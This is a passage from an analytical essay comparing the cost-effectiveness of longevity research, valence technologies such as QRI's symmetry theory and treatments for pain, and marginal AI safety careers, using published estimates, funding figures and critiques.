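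This figure assumes that metformin works, that almost everyone takes it and that radical life extension arrives on schedule. These assumptions are generous, but even if the first and last each had a one-in-ten chance of being true, the cost would be only $24 a life.

The counterfactual weakens the estimate far more, because Turchin and colleagues' figure of 250 million holds only if nobody else tests metformin, or anything better, in the decades before 2100. If another funder would run the same trial ten years later, nearly everyone alive in the 2090s would be taking the drug either way, and almost the same number would reach 2100. The donor would have added only ten years of ordinary health benefits. Ascani once made a similar estimate for the trial, but later concluded that it had put too much weight on the chance that no other research would supersede metformin.

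Turchin and colleagues also reject the opportunity cost argument's conclusion. They regard ageing and existential risk as complementary causes and write that work on ageing should not replace work on existential risk.

### Constantin and CEARCH

Sarah Constantin, who ran a non-profit that tested anti-ageing interventions, published a more modest model in 2019 that leaves out escape velocity and longer lives. Constantin imagined a therapy that delays age-related disease by ten years from the age of 50, so that a 60-year-old, for example, has the disease risk of a 50-year-old today. Using global health statistics, Constantin estimated that the therapy would avert 176.8 million DALYs a year. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so averting one is roughly the same as gaining a QALY.

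Constantin then used Cotton-Barratt's formula for problems of unknown difficulty. Rearranged to give a cost per DALY, the formula divides yearly research spending by $T \times B$, where $T$ is the tractability term $p/\ln(y/z)$ and $B$ is the yearly benefit. Constantin let $T$ range from 0.1 to 1, with an average of 0.56, which makes $T \times B$ about 99 million DALYs.

The estimated cost per DALY depends on what counts as ageing research. Constantin estimated that ageing research receives $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion a year. Dividing by 99 million DALYs gives $18 to $45 per DALY, and the model's reported figure was about $42. Spending on all age-related diseases, including cancer and Alzheimer's, was about $104 billion, which gives $1,050 per DALY. Constantin concluded that ageing research could match or beat the best global health programmes.

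The comparison with those programmes appears to contain an error, because Constantin put bed nets at $437.50 per DALY but also gave their cost as $1,965 for about 8 DALYs, or $246 per DALY. At the lower price, ageing research is about six times as cost-effective as nets if only specialised research counts, and about a quarter as cost-effective if all disease research counts. The two are equally cost-effective if roughly a fifth of disease research counts. A reader of the model pointed out that GiveWell had recently cut the value it gave to saving a young child from 36.5 DALYs to 7. With the older value, nets would cost about $54 per DALY, and the advantage of ageing research would almost disappear.

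Two of the model's choices favour ageing research. The $42 figure combines a broad measure of benefit, covering all diseases of ageing, with a narrow measure of spending, a mismatch that *ITN 201* warns against. The tractability figure is also high compared with the $T$ of about 0.11 implied by Cotton-Barratt's assumptions about nuclear fusion. Using that value would raise Constantin's range from $42–1,050 to about $220–5,400.

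The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) looks for unusually cost-effective causes. After a brief investigation, it tentatively concluded that extra money for life extension research falls short of its bar of ten times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's recommendations.

CEARCH based one step on a prediction by Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of rejuvenation research, that ten times as much money would double the speed of work at the SENS Research Foundation. CEARCH thought this was probably optimistic, given how much de Grey had invested in the cause. It assumed that the foundation would spend $20 million a year after a large windfall, so that an extra $10 million would yield

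$$\left(\frac{30}{20}\right)^{\log_{10} 2} - 1 \approx 0.13$$

of a year's additional progress, or about 47 days. A critic replied that the windfall was a one-off and that the foundation's spending never came near $20 million. With a budget of $5 million, the same gift would buy about 0.39 of a year.

But this step cannot explain CEARCH's pessimism. If $10 million brought the end of ageing forward by 47 days, it would save 4.7 million people at about $2 each. CEARCH must have reduced the value heavily elsewhere, perhaps because radical life extension may be impossible, or because one foundation's progress is only a small part of what the field needs.

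The two findings conflict less than they seem. Constantin asked whether ageing research could compete with bed nets, while CEARCH asked whether it was ten times better than GiveWell's charities. With the slip corrected, even Constantin's most favourable estimate makes ageing research only six times better than nets, which is below CEARCH's threshold. Someone who accepted both findings could reasonably fund ageing research as a good cause without expecting it to beat every alternative.

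### How much the world spends

Constantin's spending figures date from around 2017, and private investment has since grown much larger. Public spending on the biology of ageing is still small. The US National Institute on Aging spends most of its $4.5 billion budget on neuroscience, mainly Alzheimer's disease, and only $346 million on ageing biology. The European Union's programme for large research consortia awarded €23 million to ageing biology projects between 2021 and 2025, and the European Research Council has awarded €188 million since 2014. Cox puts British spending in the low millions of pounds at best. Together these come to less than $400 million a year, excluding China, Japan and other countries.

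Investors put in far more, with private financing reaching $8.49 billion in 2024, according to the Lifespan Research Institute's *Longevity Investment More Than Doubled to $8.5bn in 2024* (2025), which covers 25 categories, including reproductive longevity and immunity. Longevity.Technology's *Longevity biotech investment 2026* (2026) reports $5.72 billion for longevity biotechnology in 2025 and $3.74 billion for the first quarter of 2026, including $1.5 billion from a single deal. These sums are money that companies raised, including debt, so they do not directly measure research spending.

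| What counts as ageing research | Yearly spending | Increase from an extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| US federal spending on ageing biology (2025) | $346 million | 2.9% |
| Public spending above plus private longevity biotechnology (2025) | about $6.1 billion | 0.16% |
| All research on age-related disease (about 2017) | $104 billion | 0.01% |

The same gift is about 300 times as large a share of the first total as of the last. The total in the middle row is the most useful for a donor who wants to fund ageing research in general, and it weakens the claim that the field is neglected. That total is about six times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

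### Whether rich people will pay anyway

Effective altruists usually look for beneficiaries who cannot pay for help themselves, such as animals or people in extreme poverty. Billionaires age too and can fund longevity research themselves, so altruists may have little to add. Al Bayan's *5.6 تريليونات دولار في مواجهة الشيخوخة* cites a report by the Swiss bank UBS in which Joel Mokyr, a Nobel laureate in economics, says life extension finds funding fairly easily because some billionaires seem to want to live forever and can afford to lose large sums. Altos Labs started with $3 billion to work mainly on reprogramming. Its chief executive, Hal Barron, told Weinkove that the whole approach might fail, but that the company at least has enough money to find out.

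Much of what rich people buy to extend their own lives does little for longevity research. BBC Science Focus' *Why billionaires could reverse ageing for everyone* surveys their supplements and regimens and finds none likely to help them live much longer than average. Investors also have reason to avoid treatments that nobody can patent. Barzilai says drug companies won't help pay for TAME, a trial of metformin, because the drug is old. He also says a billionaire who had planned to fund the trial lost his money. TAME has struggled for years to raise a sum that is less than 1 per cent of one year's private investment.

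TAME's difficulties are good evidence that rich people will not pay for everything useful. They could also mean that informed funders doubt metformin. Constantin noted that metformin has a small effect in mice compared with other interventions, and that the trial's planners chose it for its long safety record. Donors may do better to fund biomarkers, which every company needs but none has much reason to pay for alone. Andrew Steele, who wrote a book on ageing science, estimates that testing promising drugs in trials large enough to yield reliable biomarkers would cost $70 million to $100 million. Paying for such shared tools probably does much more good than putting the same amount into a well-funded start-up.

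### Spillovers and bottlenecks

General biomedical research also contributes to progress against ageing. A commenter on Constantin's model pointed out that de Grey's programme includes curing cancer and depends on advances in stem cells and genetic engineering, fields far larger than ageing research. If those fields determine how fast ageing research advances, an extra ageing specialist may spend years waiting for others to build the necessary tools.

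Constantin accepted part of this, but replied that most cancer treatments do nothing to slow ageing, that specialists carry out nearly all studies of lifespan, and that ageing researchers discovered senolytics. Ascani agreed that stem cell and cancer research has plenty of money, and thought donors should look at neglected parts of the problem, such as damage to mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. If every part needs a solution, progress on the slowest one could be worth more than its share of the budget suggests, although solving it would achieve little until the others are ready.

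Even good ideas take a long time to reach patients. Weinkove reports that a study of ageing in mice takes four to five years and costs £1 million to £3 million, and that British researchers struggle to get permission to study mice older than 24 months. Human trials are often too small to detect an effect against the natural variation between people, so they cannot justify a larger trial. Companies usually have to test their drugs on a particular disease, because regulators don't accept ageing as a target.

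These obstacles limit what extra laboratory biologists can add more than what extra money can. A donor can pay for a bigger trial, and Barzilai has listed 11 other drugs that could benefit from one, while another biologist mostly adds candidate treatments to an already long queue for trials. De Grey has said that talent is a greater constraint than money, but the obstacles in Weinkove's interviews are mostly money, rules and the length of studies. The most valuable recruit may be someone who can shorten the queue, perhaps by persuading a regulator to accept a biomarker, as Cox is trying to do in Britain. People who work on AI policy are more likely to have that skill than machine-learning engineers are, so the opportunity cost of AI policy work may be higher.

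### What longer lives would do to society

Longevity research would be less valuable if its treatments kept people alive without keeping them well. Lifespans have grown faster than healthy lifespans around the world, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *The Biology of Aging* (2025). Deborah Dunn-Walters, an ageing researcher at the University of Surrey, asks whether anti-ageing drugs would just postpone frailty, but she doesn't consider that a reason not to try. Science|Business points out that if frailty came a decade later, people would still spend a larger proportion of their lives in good health.

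Kuruc and Manley estimate the wider effects of delaying age-related decline by 20 years without changing its length. They expect income per person to rise by more than 50 per cent for each year in which the treatment is available. About 25 percentage points would come from having fewer dependants for each worker, and another 25 from the higher productivity of a larger population. They value the extra years of life at a further 30 per cent of income or more. The gain from fewer dependants requires people to retire later, which many governments already find hard to arrange, and the gain from a larger population is more speculative. Their reply to fears of overcrowding is stronger, because they expect the world's population to peak and then fall later this century, and longer lives would only slow that fall.

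Inequality is a more serious concern. Andrew Scott, an economist at London Business School, worries that private funders will favour expensive treatments that extend the lives of the rich, and thinks public money is more likely to produce treatments that keep ordinary people healthy. This gives altruists a reason to fund cheap drugs such as metformin even if private companies would eventually succeed without their help. Some people also hope that the prospect of a long life would make AI developers less hurried, though longer lives could equally give them more years to build dangerous systems.

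The hardest social objection to longevity research is that it could let people hold power for longer. Perera recounts that at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, open microphones picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. An autocrat's death is sometimes a country's only chance to change course. Long-lived executives, professors and judges could cause a milder form of the same problem, but term limits and retirement rules can address it.

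A thought experiment from Kuruc and Manley applies to the worry that longer lives would prolong dictatorships. If people had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer than they do, nobody would propose making everyone age sooner to get the supposed benefits. Few would accept 20 fewer years for eight billion people to be rid of a handful of dictators. This reply is less convincing if one long-lived regime could do lasting harm to the whole world. The worry also remains if a donor only brings the therapies forward by a short time, because they would save any dictator who would otherwise have died in that interval.

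## The case for valence technologies

Premise 2 also applies to valence technologies. People's feelings depend on their brains as well as their circumstances. A rich and well-loved person can be severely depressed, and a pay rise does not stop cluster headaches, which cause some of the worst pain known to medicine. If researchers could change the brain processes behind such feelings, they could relieve suffering that better circumstances do not. This case is harder to assess than the one for longevity research because valence technologies range from approved painkillers to a plan to redesign the nervous systems of wild animals.

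### Pearce's abolitionist project

That plan comes from the British philosopher David Pearce. In his 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he argued that humanity can and should use biotechnology to eliminate all suffering in sentient life. Supporters call the plan the Abolitionist Project. The Existential Hope Podcast's *David Pearce on Ending Suffering and Reimagining Humanity* presents the idea alongside radical life extension, which Pearce also discusses.

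Pearce imagines "gradients of bliss" rather than the same constant bliss for everyone. Some experiences would still feel better than others, but even the worst would feel good. A person who touched a hot stove would still pull away, because touching it would feel much less good than not touching it. Feelings could therefore still guide behaviour, which is Pearce's answer to the worry that creatures without pain would not survive.

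Nobody can fund the whole project today, because it would need genetic changes across many species and the consent of most of humanity. But an extra dollar can fund research into what makes experience good or bad, ways to measure it, and treatments for people who are suffering now.

### The symmetry theory

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), founded in 2018, works mainly on theory and measurement. Pearce sits on its board. One of its main goals is a "valence meter", a device that could measure, from the brain alone, how good or bad an experience feels. With a reliable meter, researchers could compare treatments directly and learn something about the feelings of infants, animals and paralysed patients who cannot describe them. QRI also wants to build non-invasive devices that raise valence.

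The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) says the work rests on two assumptions. Valence realism holds that valence is a real and well-defined property of an experience, as temperature is of water. Qualia formalism holds that mathematics can represent the structure of any experience exactly. In *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, Gómez-Emilsson (2020) compares the hoped-for result to the discovery that four equations describe lightning, magnets and electric currents. He contrasts it with the search for a "life force", which failed because life turned out to be a lot of complicated chemistry. Whether consciousness will resemble electromagnetism or life in this respect is an open question. QRI assumes it will resemble electromagnetism because it finds that assumption more productive.

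The symmetry theory of valence, which QRI's co-founder Michael Johnson proposed in 2016, holds that the more symmetrical the mathematical object representing an experience is, the more pleasant the experience is. An object is symmetrical if some change leaves it looking the same, as a square does after a quarter turn. Gómez-Emilsson gives the example of massage, which produces smooth, regular waves of sensation, whereas pain feels like a pinch or a break in the pattern.

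No one can yet write down the mathematical object that represents a real experience, so QRI looks for traces of symmetry in brain scans. Researchers start with a map of the brain's wiring and calculate the patterns in which the brain would naturally resonate, much as a guitar string has its own set of notes. They then measure how strongly each pattern is present in a recording of brain activity. Finally, they estimate how much each pair of patterns harmonizes or clashes, and add up the results. QRI predicts that people whose brains show more harmony feel better.

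The theory makes some predictions that could prove it wrong if anyone tested them. Neuroscientists know of small "pleasure centres" whose activity goes with feeling good. Gómez-Emilsson thinks these areas work by bringing the whole brain into harmony. If he is right, stimulating them should produce no pleasure when something else prevents that harmony, and harmony produced by other means should feel good even when the pleasure centres are quiet.

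Other parts of the theory make it harder to refute. People tire of beautiful music, which Gómez-Emilsson explains by saying that a bored brain adds its own dissonance. He also expects some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly symmetrical, with a few flaws that cause intense dissonance. Both explanations may be true, but together they allow the theory to fit a pleasant pattern that stops being pleasant and a regular pattern that feels terrible. A fair test would have to fix the measure of harmony before anyone looked at how the volunteers felt.

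### Criticism of the theory

When QRI presented the theory to effective altruists in 2021, a researcher with brain imaging experience asked why nobody had run the obvious experiment of scanning people, asking them how they feel and checking whether dissonance goes with suffering. She saw no reason to expect this link, since unsynchronized brain activity can be useful, for instance in keeping similar memories apart. Johnson replied that QRI had little money and no peer-reviewed results yet, but hoped to have a paper under review within six months.

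Nobody seems to have run that test yet. Qualia Research Institute's *A Review of 2024 and Plans for 2025* lists two papers accepted by journals and three under review. Their subjects include abstract objects, cluster headaches and states of meditation in which experience seems to stop, but none is a direct test of the symmetry theory. QRI also published 38 reports from two retreats where experienced meditators, physicists and others took the psychedelics ayahuasca or 5-MeO-DMT in legal settings. It believes it learned more at the retreats than in months of ordinary work. Such reports can suggest ideas but cannot confirm them, because the participants were hand-picked and knew what they had taken.

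Another critic raised a problem about cause and effect. People who suffer say so and try to make it stop, so suffering must affect particular nerve cells. But it is hard for any one cell to detect a pattern spread across the whole brain. The critic compared the theory to judging how well a video game character is doing by looking for regular patterns in the computer's memory. Even if the patterns happened to match how well the character was doing, they wouldn't explain it. Johnson answered that the brain might move towards symmetry at every scale, from small circuits to the whole, so that local and global patterns affect each other. He also conceded that the theory can't specify which measure of symmetry to use until someone has a full mathematical theory of consciousness. This is a large concession, because the central claim has no definite meaning until then.

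Some people doubt that the research would matter much even if it succeeded. A philosopher commenting on the Qualia Research Institute's plans compared them to founding an institute in 1939 to define what winning a war means, and thought the work could wait for advanced AI anyway. Another commenter replied that the Allies understood war well enough to act, whereas people don't understand suffering that well. Both have a point. People can tell that a kidney stone hurts without a theory of valence, but they have very little basis for comparing a year of depression with the life of a caged hen.

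### Treatments that change valence now

Doctors have long changed valence directly without an agreed theory of it. If the symmetry theory is wrong, most of the case for valence technologies still holds, because the case depends on treatments that researchers found without using that theory.

Electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors cause a brief seizure under anaesthetic, is an established treatment for severe depression. Magnetic stimulation, which alters activity near the surface of the brain, is another. Researchers at Stanford University compressed the usual six weeks of magnetic treatment into five days and tested it in a trial of 29 people whose depression had resisted other treatments. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by an average of 52 per cent in the treated group and 11 per cent in the group given a sham version, although trials this small often overestimate effects.

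People interested in valence are drawn to focused ultrasound because it can reach deep parts of the brain without surgery. A team at the University of Utah aimed it at an area involved in the unpleasantness of pain. Twenty people with chronic pain each received real and sham stimulation in random order. Sixty per cent had meaningful relief on the first day after the real stimulation, compared with 15 per cent after the sham. In 2025 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin published a study of 29 people with depression, anxiety or trauma-related disorders. In the double-blind part, ultrasound reduced activity in the amygdala, a deep structure involved in fear. The patients' mood also improved over three weeks of treatment, but that part had no sham group, so the improvement could be a placebo effect. Ultrasound is promising, but it is years behind magnetic stimulation in development.

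Drugs have much more evidence behind them, but their effects are mostly modest. An analysis of 522 trials of antidepressants found that on average they beat placebo by about 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved suzetrigine, a painkiller that blocks a channel in pain-sensing nerves and so avoids the brain effects that make opioids addictive. In two trials with about 2,200 surgical patients, it reduced pain over 48 hours more than placebo did, by an average of 1 point out of 10 after one kind of operation and 0.6 points after the other. It did no better than a standard opioid combined with paracetamol. Suzetrigine matters a great deal because it is safer than opioids, but it is not a large step towards abolishing pain.

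Psychedelics have raised greater hopes. In June 2025, the drug company Compass Pathways reported results from a trial of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, in 258 people with treatment-resistant depression. The company said that six weeks after a single dose, depression scores had fallen 3.6 points more than with placebo on a 60-point scale. Most people can tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so part of the benefit may come from expectation. A second late-stage psychedelic trial finished enrolling patients at 30 US sites in 2025, according to Usona Institute's *2025 Annual Impact Report*.

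The most striking evidence for Pearce's ideas comes from people with rare mutations. Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, has felt almost no pain or anxiety all her life. Geneticists traced this to a mutation that raises her level of anandamide, a substance the body makes that resembles the active ingredient in cannabis. She has led a normal life, though she is forgetful and sometimes notices a burn only when she smells it. Her case shows that a person can function well with very little suffering, though others may not be able to get the same result safely. A drug designed to raise anandamide failed to relieve arthritis pain, and in 2016 a trial of another in France killed one volunteer, probably because the drug affected other targets. No approved gene-editing treatment reproduces her condition.

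Meditation is the cheapest approach. In a British trial from 2025, 234 people who were still depressed after a full course of talking therapy received usual care, either alone or with an eight-week mindfulness course. Six months later, the mindfulness group scored 2.5 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Some experienced meditators also report jhanas, states of absorption they describe as intensely joyful. QRI has worked with Harvard researchers on brain recordings of these states. If ordinary people could learn them quickly, meditation would be much closer to what Pearce has in mind, but the people who report them have usually sought them out and practised for a long time.

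Nearly all the good evidence for valence technologies concerns people who are ill, and shows partial relief for weeks or months. Little evidence suggests that any current method can lift the ordinary mood of healthy people for years. A donor who believes in valence technologies can reasonably expect better painkillers and depression treatments in the near future, but anything more is unlikely.

### How neglected the field is

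The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) used about $125,000 from its founding in 2018 to early 2021, when most of its core team worked unpaid. At that point QRI said money limited it more than talent did, and asked for $1.5 million to cover two years, mainly to pay the existing team and hire two engineers and a computational neuroscientist.

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) fell far short of that. It received $1.18 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024, more than half of it in 2021, according to Siviq, a site that republishes charities' tax filings. Its spending has exceeded its income every year since 2021. QRI spent $204,500 in 2022, according to Intellispect, then about $354,000 in 2023 and $291,000 in 2024. It ended 2024 with net assets of about $158,000, roughly half a year's expenses. In *QRI Research Revealed*, a fundraising presentation from November 2025, QRI asked for $1.5 million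 again, this time for its 2026 programme alone. It promised technologies that ease pain and peer-reviewed papers on its main lines of research.

$1.5 million is about 0.15 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. If QRI's programme is any good, the cost of funding it would be trivial, but its small budget is not evidence that it is good. Donors have known about QRI for years, and some probably read the criticism and decided not to fund it.

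The field looks very different if it includes mainstream research. The US National Institute of Mental Health alone has a budget of about $2 billion a year, and drug companies spend heavily on pain and depression. Cotton-Barratt's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a working valence meter would be worth $1 billion a year, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of getting one by the time the field has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. If the field consists of QRI in 2024, an extra dollar yields

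$$\frac{0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{\$291{,}000 \times \ln 100} \approx \$7.50$$

If we count the mental health institute's whole budget as spending on the field, the same calculation gives a tenth of a cent. The smaller budget is right only if ordinary neuroscience contributes almost nothing to the problem, which is hard to believe because QRI itself builds on other people's methods for analysing brain scans.

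The case for valence technologies is stronger for particular conditions than for the field as a whole. In a paper that the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) listed as under review in 2024, its researchers argued that cluster headache affects as many people as multiple sclerosis but receives a tiny fraction of the research money. They blame health statistics that undervalue extreme pain. QRI believes that pain scales are roughly logarithmic, so that each step up multiplies the suffering and a 10 is many times worse than a 5. If so, QALYs and DALYs greatly understate the benefit of preventing the worst pain.

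High-flow oxygen is already an effective treatment for many cluster headache attacks. In one trial, it gave adequate relief within 15 minutes in 78 per cent of attacks, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary air. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) supports ClusterFree, a campaign for the psychedelic DMT as a treatment. The evidence for DMT consists mainly of patients' own reports, which justify a proper trial but not much more. A donor could help pay for a DMT trial, or for oxygen for patients who can't get it, without accepting QRI's views on consciousness.

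### Whether valence is one quantity

A valence meter could give a single reading only if there is a single thing to measure. Psychologists have some evidence that there is. According to Gómez-Emilsson, their analyses show that valence and arousal (how energetic a feeling is) account for about 60 per cent of the variation in how people use emotional words. He also found valence to be the most important dimension in his survey of drug experiences. But people can rank films or restaurants from good to bad without a single physical quantity underlying the ranking.

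Brain imaging gives mixed support for the idea that pleasant and unpleasant feelings share a single scale. Ishizu and Zeki (2011), in *Toward A Brain-Based Theory of Beauty*, scanned 21 people while they looked at paintings and listened to music. Activity in one area at the front of the brain rose with how beautiful they found the paintings or music, which suggests a common scale for at least two pleasures. This doesn't establish whether the scale extends to pain and grief. *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* describes a meta-analysis that found only weak evidence for a brain system whose activity rises steadily from unpleasant to pleasant, and also weak evidence for separate pleasure and displeasure systems. The same flexible set of regions seemed to respond to both good and bad feelings, though some of that activity may reflect arousal.

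These findings don't rule out a meter that reads a pattern across many regions, which is what QRI wants to build. Mixed feelings are a more awkward problem. Gómez-Emilsson describes someone who is enjoying a concert, needs the toilet and has just been through a break-up, and he thinks there is still an overall answer to whether this person is having a good time. Yet QRI criticises utilitarian philosophers for treating a mixture of extreme pleasure and extreme suffering as equivalent to feeling nothing, and a meter with a single reading would have the same flaw.

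Whether pain and sadness lie on one scale matters if altruists hope to use valence to compare causes or to replace the QALY. For most treatments it doesn't matter, because a patient can report less pain either way.

### Motivation and misuse

Pain protects people. Geneticists who studied families in Pakistan with a mutation that blocks all pain learned of a boy who walked on burning coals for street audiences and died before he was 14, after jumping from a roof. Low mood may also have uses, such as getting people to give up on a hopeless plan. The Qualia Research Institute accepts that suffering is sometimes useful and recommends "a light touch" when it is, but argues that much suffering only degrades people. Cluster headaches are a clear example, since they don't signal an injury or teach the patient anything. Treating such cases carries almost no risk to motivation. Raising everyone's mood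 carries more risk, and Pearce's gradients are a reasonable answer to it in principle, but nobody has tried them.

Drugs of abuse show what can go wrong with valence technologies. Gómez-Emilsson notes that methamphetamine feels wonderful but ruins lives because users begin to organise everything around it. He concludes that feeling good is necessary for deep healing but far from sufficient. A device with the same effect and no physical side effects might be even harder to stop using.

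Other people could also misuse the technology. An employer might use it to make a miserable job feel tolerable instead of improving the job, and a government could do the same with a whole population. QRI opposes forcing bliss on anyone, but it could not control its inventions once others could copy them. The same knowledge might also let someone inflict worse suffering than any existing torture. These risks are a weaker objection to better painkillers than to a general theory of how to set valence at will, which is what QRI most wants.

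### Vinding's critique of the project

Vinding, who earlier criticised the priority altruists give to AI, has also argued against prioritising the abolition of suffering through biotechnology. He agrees with Pearce that minimising suffering matters most, and thinks humanity should abolish suffering if that is the best way to minimise it. His *Priorities for reducing suffering* addresses the narrower question of what the most dedicated people should do now with their limited time and money.

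His most important argument is that altruists should concentrate on the worst possible futures because those contain most of the expected suffering, just as a government that wants more tax revenue concentrates on the rich. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance of a future with 100 units of suffering and a 1 per cent chance of one with 100,000. The likely future contributes 99 units to the expected total and the terrible one contributes 1,000. Halving the suffering in the likely future therefore does about as much good as cutting the chance of the terrible one from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent. A world that completes the Abolitionist Project is almost by definition not one of the terrible futures, so finishing the project a century sooner leaves most of the expected suffering unchanged.

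The argument is sound if altruists can do something about the terrible futures. If they don't know how to change that 1 per cent even slightly, they can help only by improving the likely future.

Vinding also thinks that the main obstacle is a lack of will, and that Pearce mostly agrees. Factory farming causes enormous suffering, and ending it requires no new technology, yet most people continue to pay for it. Pearce replies that people can seriously debate abolishing suffering only when they know what is technically possible. Vinding accepts that this is true of some people, but doubts that hopelessness explains most of the indifference. The factory farming example supports Vinding's view of animal suffering, but it is less convincing for human pain, because patients and governments are usually eager to use a good treatment once one exists.

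Removing the capacity to suffer might also weaken the motive to help others, since some studies suggest that people who have suffered become more empathetic. Vinding would prefer that any genetic work aim to increase compassion. QRI, by contrast, believes that people who feel well have more energy to help others and that much conflict comes from inner dissatisfaction. Both effects could be real, and the balance probably depends on how severe the suffering is.

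Defenders of abolishing suffering could compare it to eradicating smallpox. Eradication was surely the best way to prevent a future with vast amounts of smallpox, so perhaps abolition is the best way to prevent a future with vast amounts of suffering. Vinding answers that smallpox was a much simpler target and, unlike suffering, had no function in the animals it affected. He adds that if smallpox still existed, governments would already be working to eradicate it, so a small group worried about smallpox in the distant future might do more by working on something governments neglect.

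Vinding also objects to the word "abolish". People tend to value helping 10 out of 10 individuals more than helping 10 out of 100, although the benefit is the same, so a promise of complete abolition can make a project seem better than it is. Such a promise also invites objections that a plan to reduce intense suffering would avoid. But he admits that Pearce's optimism slowly led him to care about suffering, and thinks it may do the same for others.

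Little of this counts against a trial for cluster headaches, which is a way to reduce intense suffering without changing human nature. Vinding thinks promoting the larger project is probably much better than the vast majority of things people could do, but he doubts that it belongs among the ten best ways to prevent the worst futures.

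## What one more person or dollar in AI safety achieves

Supporters and critics of AI safety mostly agree that returns diminish as a field grows. Premise 3 depends on how far returns have already diminished, that is, on how much work other people are doing and how much risk that leaves for the next person to remove.

### People and money

In September 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and related work, according to a count of staff at 115 organisations. A similar count in 2022 found about 400 people in all. Technical staff numbers were growing by about 21 per cent a year. These figures are rough, mostly guesses from organisations' websites. Commenters noted that the count left out several Chinese groups and many academics who don't call themselves safety researchers. One said his own centre, listed with 10 people, had about 18.

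The leading AI companies employ a large part of the field. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* estimates that 373 of the more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety. xAI did not respond, and the other three called the estimate too low but declined to provide a better one.

Published research has grown faster than the headcount. Researchers who used a language model to classify papers at three leading machine-learning conferences found 9 accepted safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, before that year's third conference had taken place. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with about 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could check. Most of the growth therefore comes from people outside the organisations that altruists built, and the headcount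 of 1,100 understates how much existing work a newcomer would add to.

Funding has grown fastest. The 13 funders listed in *ai safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another. If funding triples in a year while staff numbers rise by perhaps a fifth, the value of an extra dollar probably falls faster than the value of an extra person.

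Spending on AI itself is several hundred times larger. Five technology companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in the latest quarter, more than double what they spent a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Four of them could spend $740 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That would be about $400 for every dollar that the listed funders give to AI safety. The comparison is loose, since data centres also serve ordinary customers and the safety total leaves out the companies' own safety teams.

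The ratio does not measure neglectedness, because a safety researcher doesn't become more productive when Amazon builds another data centre. Spending on AI matters indirectly, because it speeds up progress, which leaves less time for safety work and may make the problem bigger.

### From average to marginal value

People easily confuse average and marginal value. For example, a 2022 table of career estimates gave safety researchers as a group a 10 per cent chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average value of a researcher, not the value of adding one more. If 1,000 people have a certain chance of averting disaster, 500 would probably have much more than half that chance, so the last 500 add less than the first.

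The creator accepted the point and added a correction, which asks what would happen if the field were half its size and fits a curve to the answer. One such curve is

$$P(n) = A\left(1 - e^{-kn}\right)$$

where $P(n)$ is the chance that $n$ researchers avert the disaster, $A$ is the most that any number of them could achieve, and $k$ sets how quickly returns diminish. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10 per cent chance. The average contribution is 0.01 percentage points each. If 500 researchers would have had an 8 per cent chance, the next recruit adds only about 0.0018 points, less than a fifth of the average. If 500 would have had a 6 per cent chance, the next recruit adds 0.0065 points. The correction can therefore be large or modest, and it depends on a question about a smaller field that nobody can answer by experiment.

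Researchers also differ greatly in talent. The table's creator argued that newcomers who know nothing about their own ability should expect to make the mean contribution, which a few outstanding people pull far above the median. That is right, but few people know so little about their ability. A student with published research and a place on a leading doctoral programme should expect to contribute more than the mean, and most other applicants should expect to contribute less.

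### One student's career

The 2026 calculator for AI safety careers assumes that risk falls by a fixed proportion each time the field's total work doubles, instead of dividing by headcount. A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania built it with the help of an AI model. The student would graduate in May 2029 and expected AI to match human abilities around 2033, after which safety work by people would be unnecessary or too late. That leaves the student about 3.6 working years.

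New graduates do less than experienced researchers. At Norwegian universities the less productive half of researchers produce 15 per cent of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person, and the student used that multiplier for the first two years. For the third and fourth years the multiplier is 0.7. The career therefore amounts to

$$2 \times 0.3 + 1.6 \times 0.7 \approx 1.7$$

years of average-quality research, in a field that will have done about 15,000 such years. The student also assumed that each doubling of the field's work cuts the risk by 5 per cent, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.75 per cent, and that there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody equally good would have done the job. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the expected number of lives saved is

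$$8 \text{ billion} \times 0.0075 \times 0.05 \times \frac{1.72}{15{,}000 \times \ln 2} \times 0.3 \approx 150$$

The fraction is the share of a doubling that one career supplies, about 1 part in 6,000.

The student put the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities at $4,000, then raised it to about $5,400 because advanced AI might soon save the same child anyway or kill everyone. At that price, saving 150 lives would take about $800,000 in donations, or $220,000 for each year worked. The student's total was higher, at $13.6 million, mainly because it covers about 90 billion people, most of them in future generations.

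The table shows how the figure of 150 changes with one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Existing lives saved |
|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| The risk of catastrophe is 0.38% | 75 |
| The risk of catastrophe is 3% | 600 |
| Each doubling cuts the risk by 10% | 300 |
| AI matches human abilities two years sooner | 40 |
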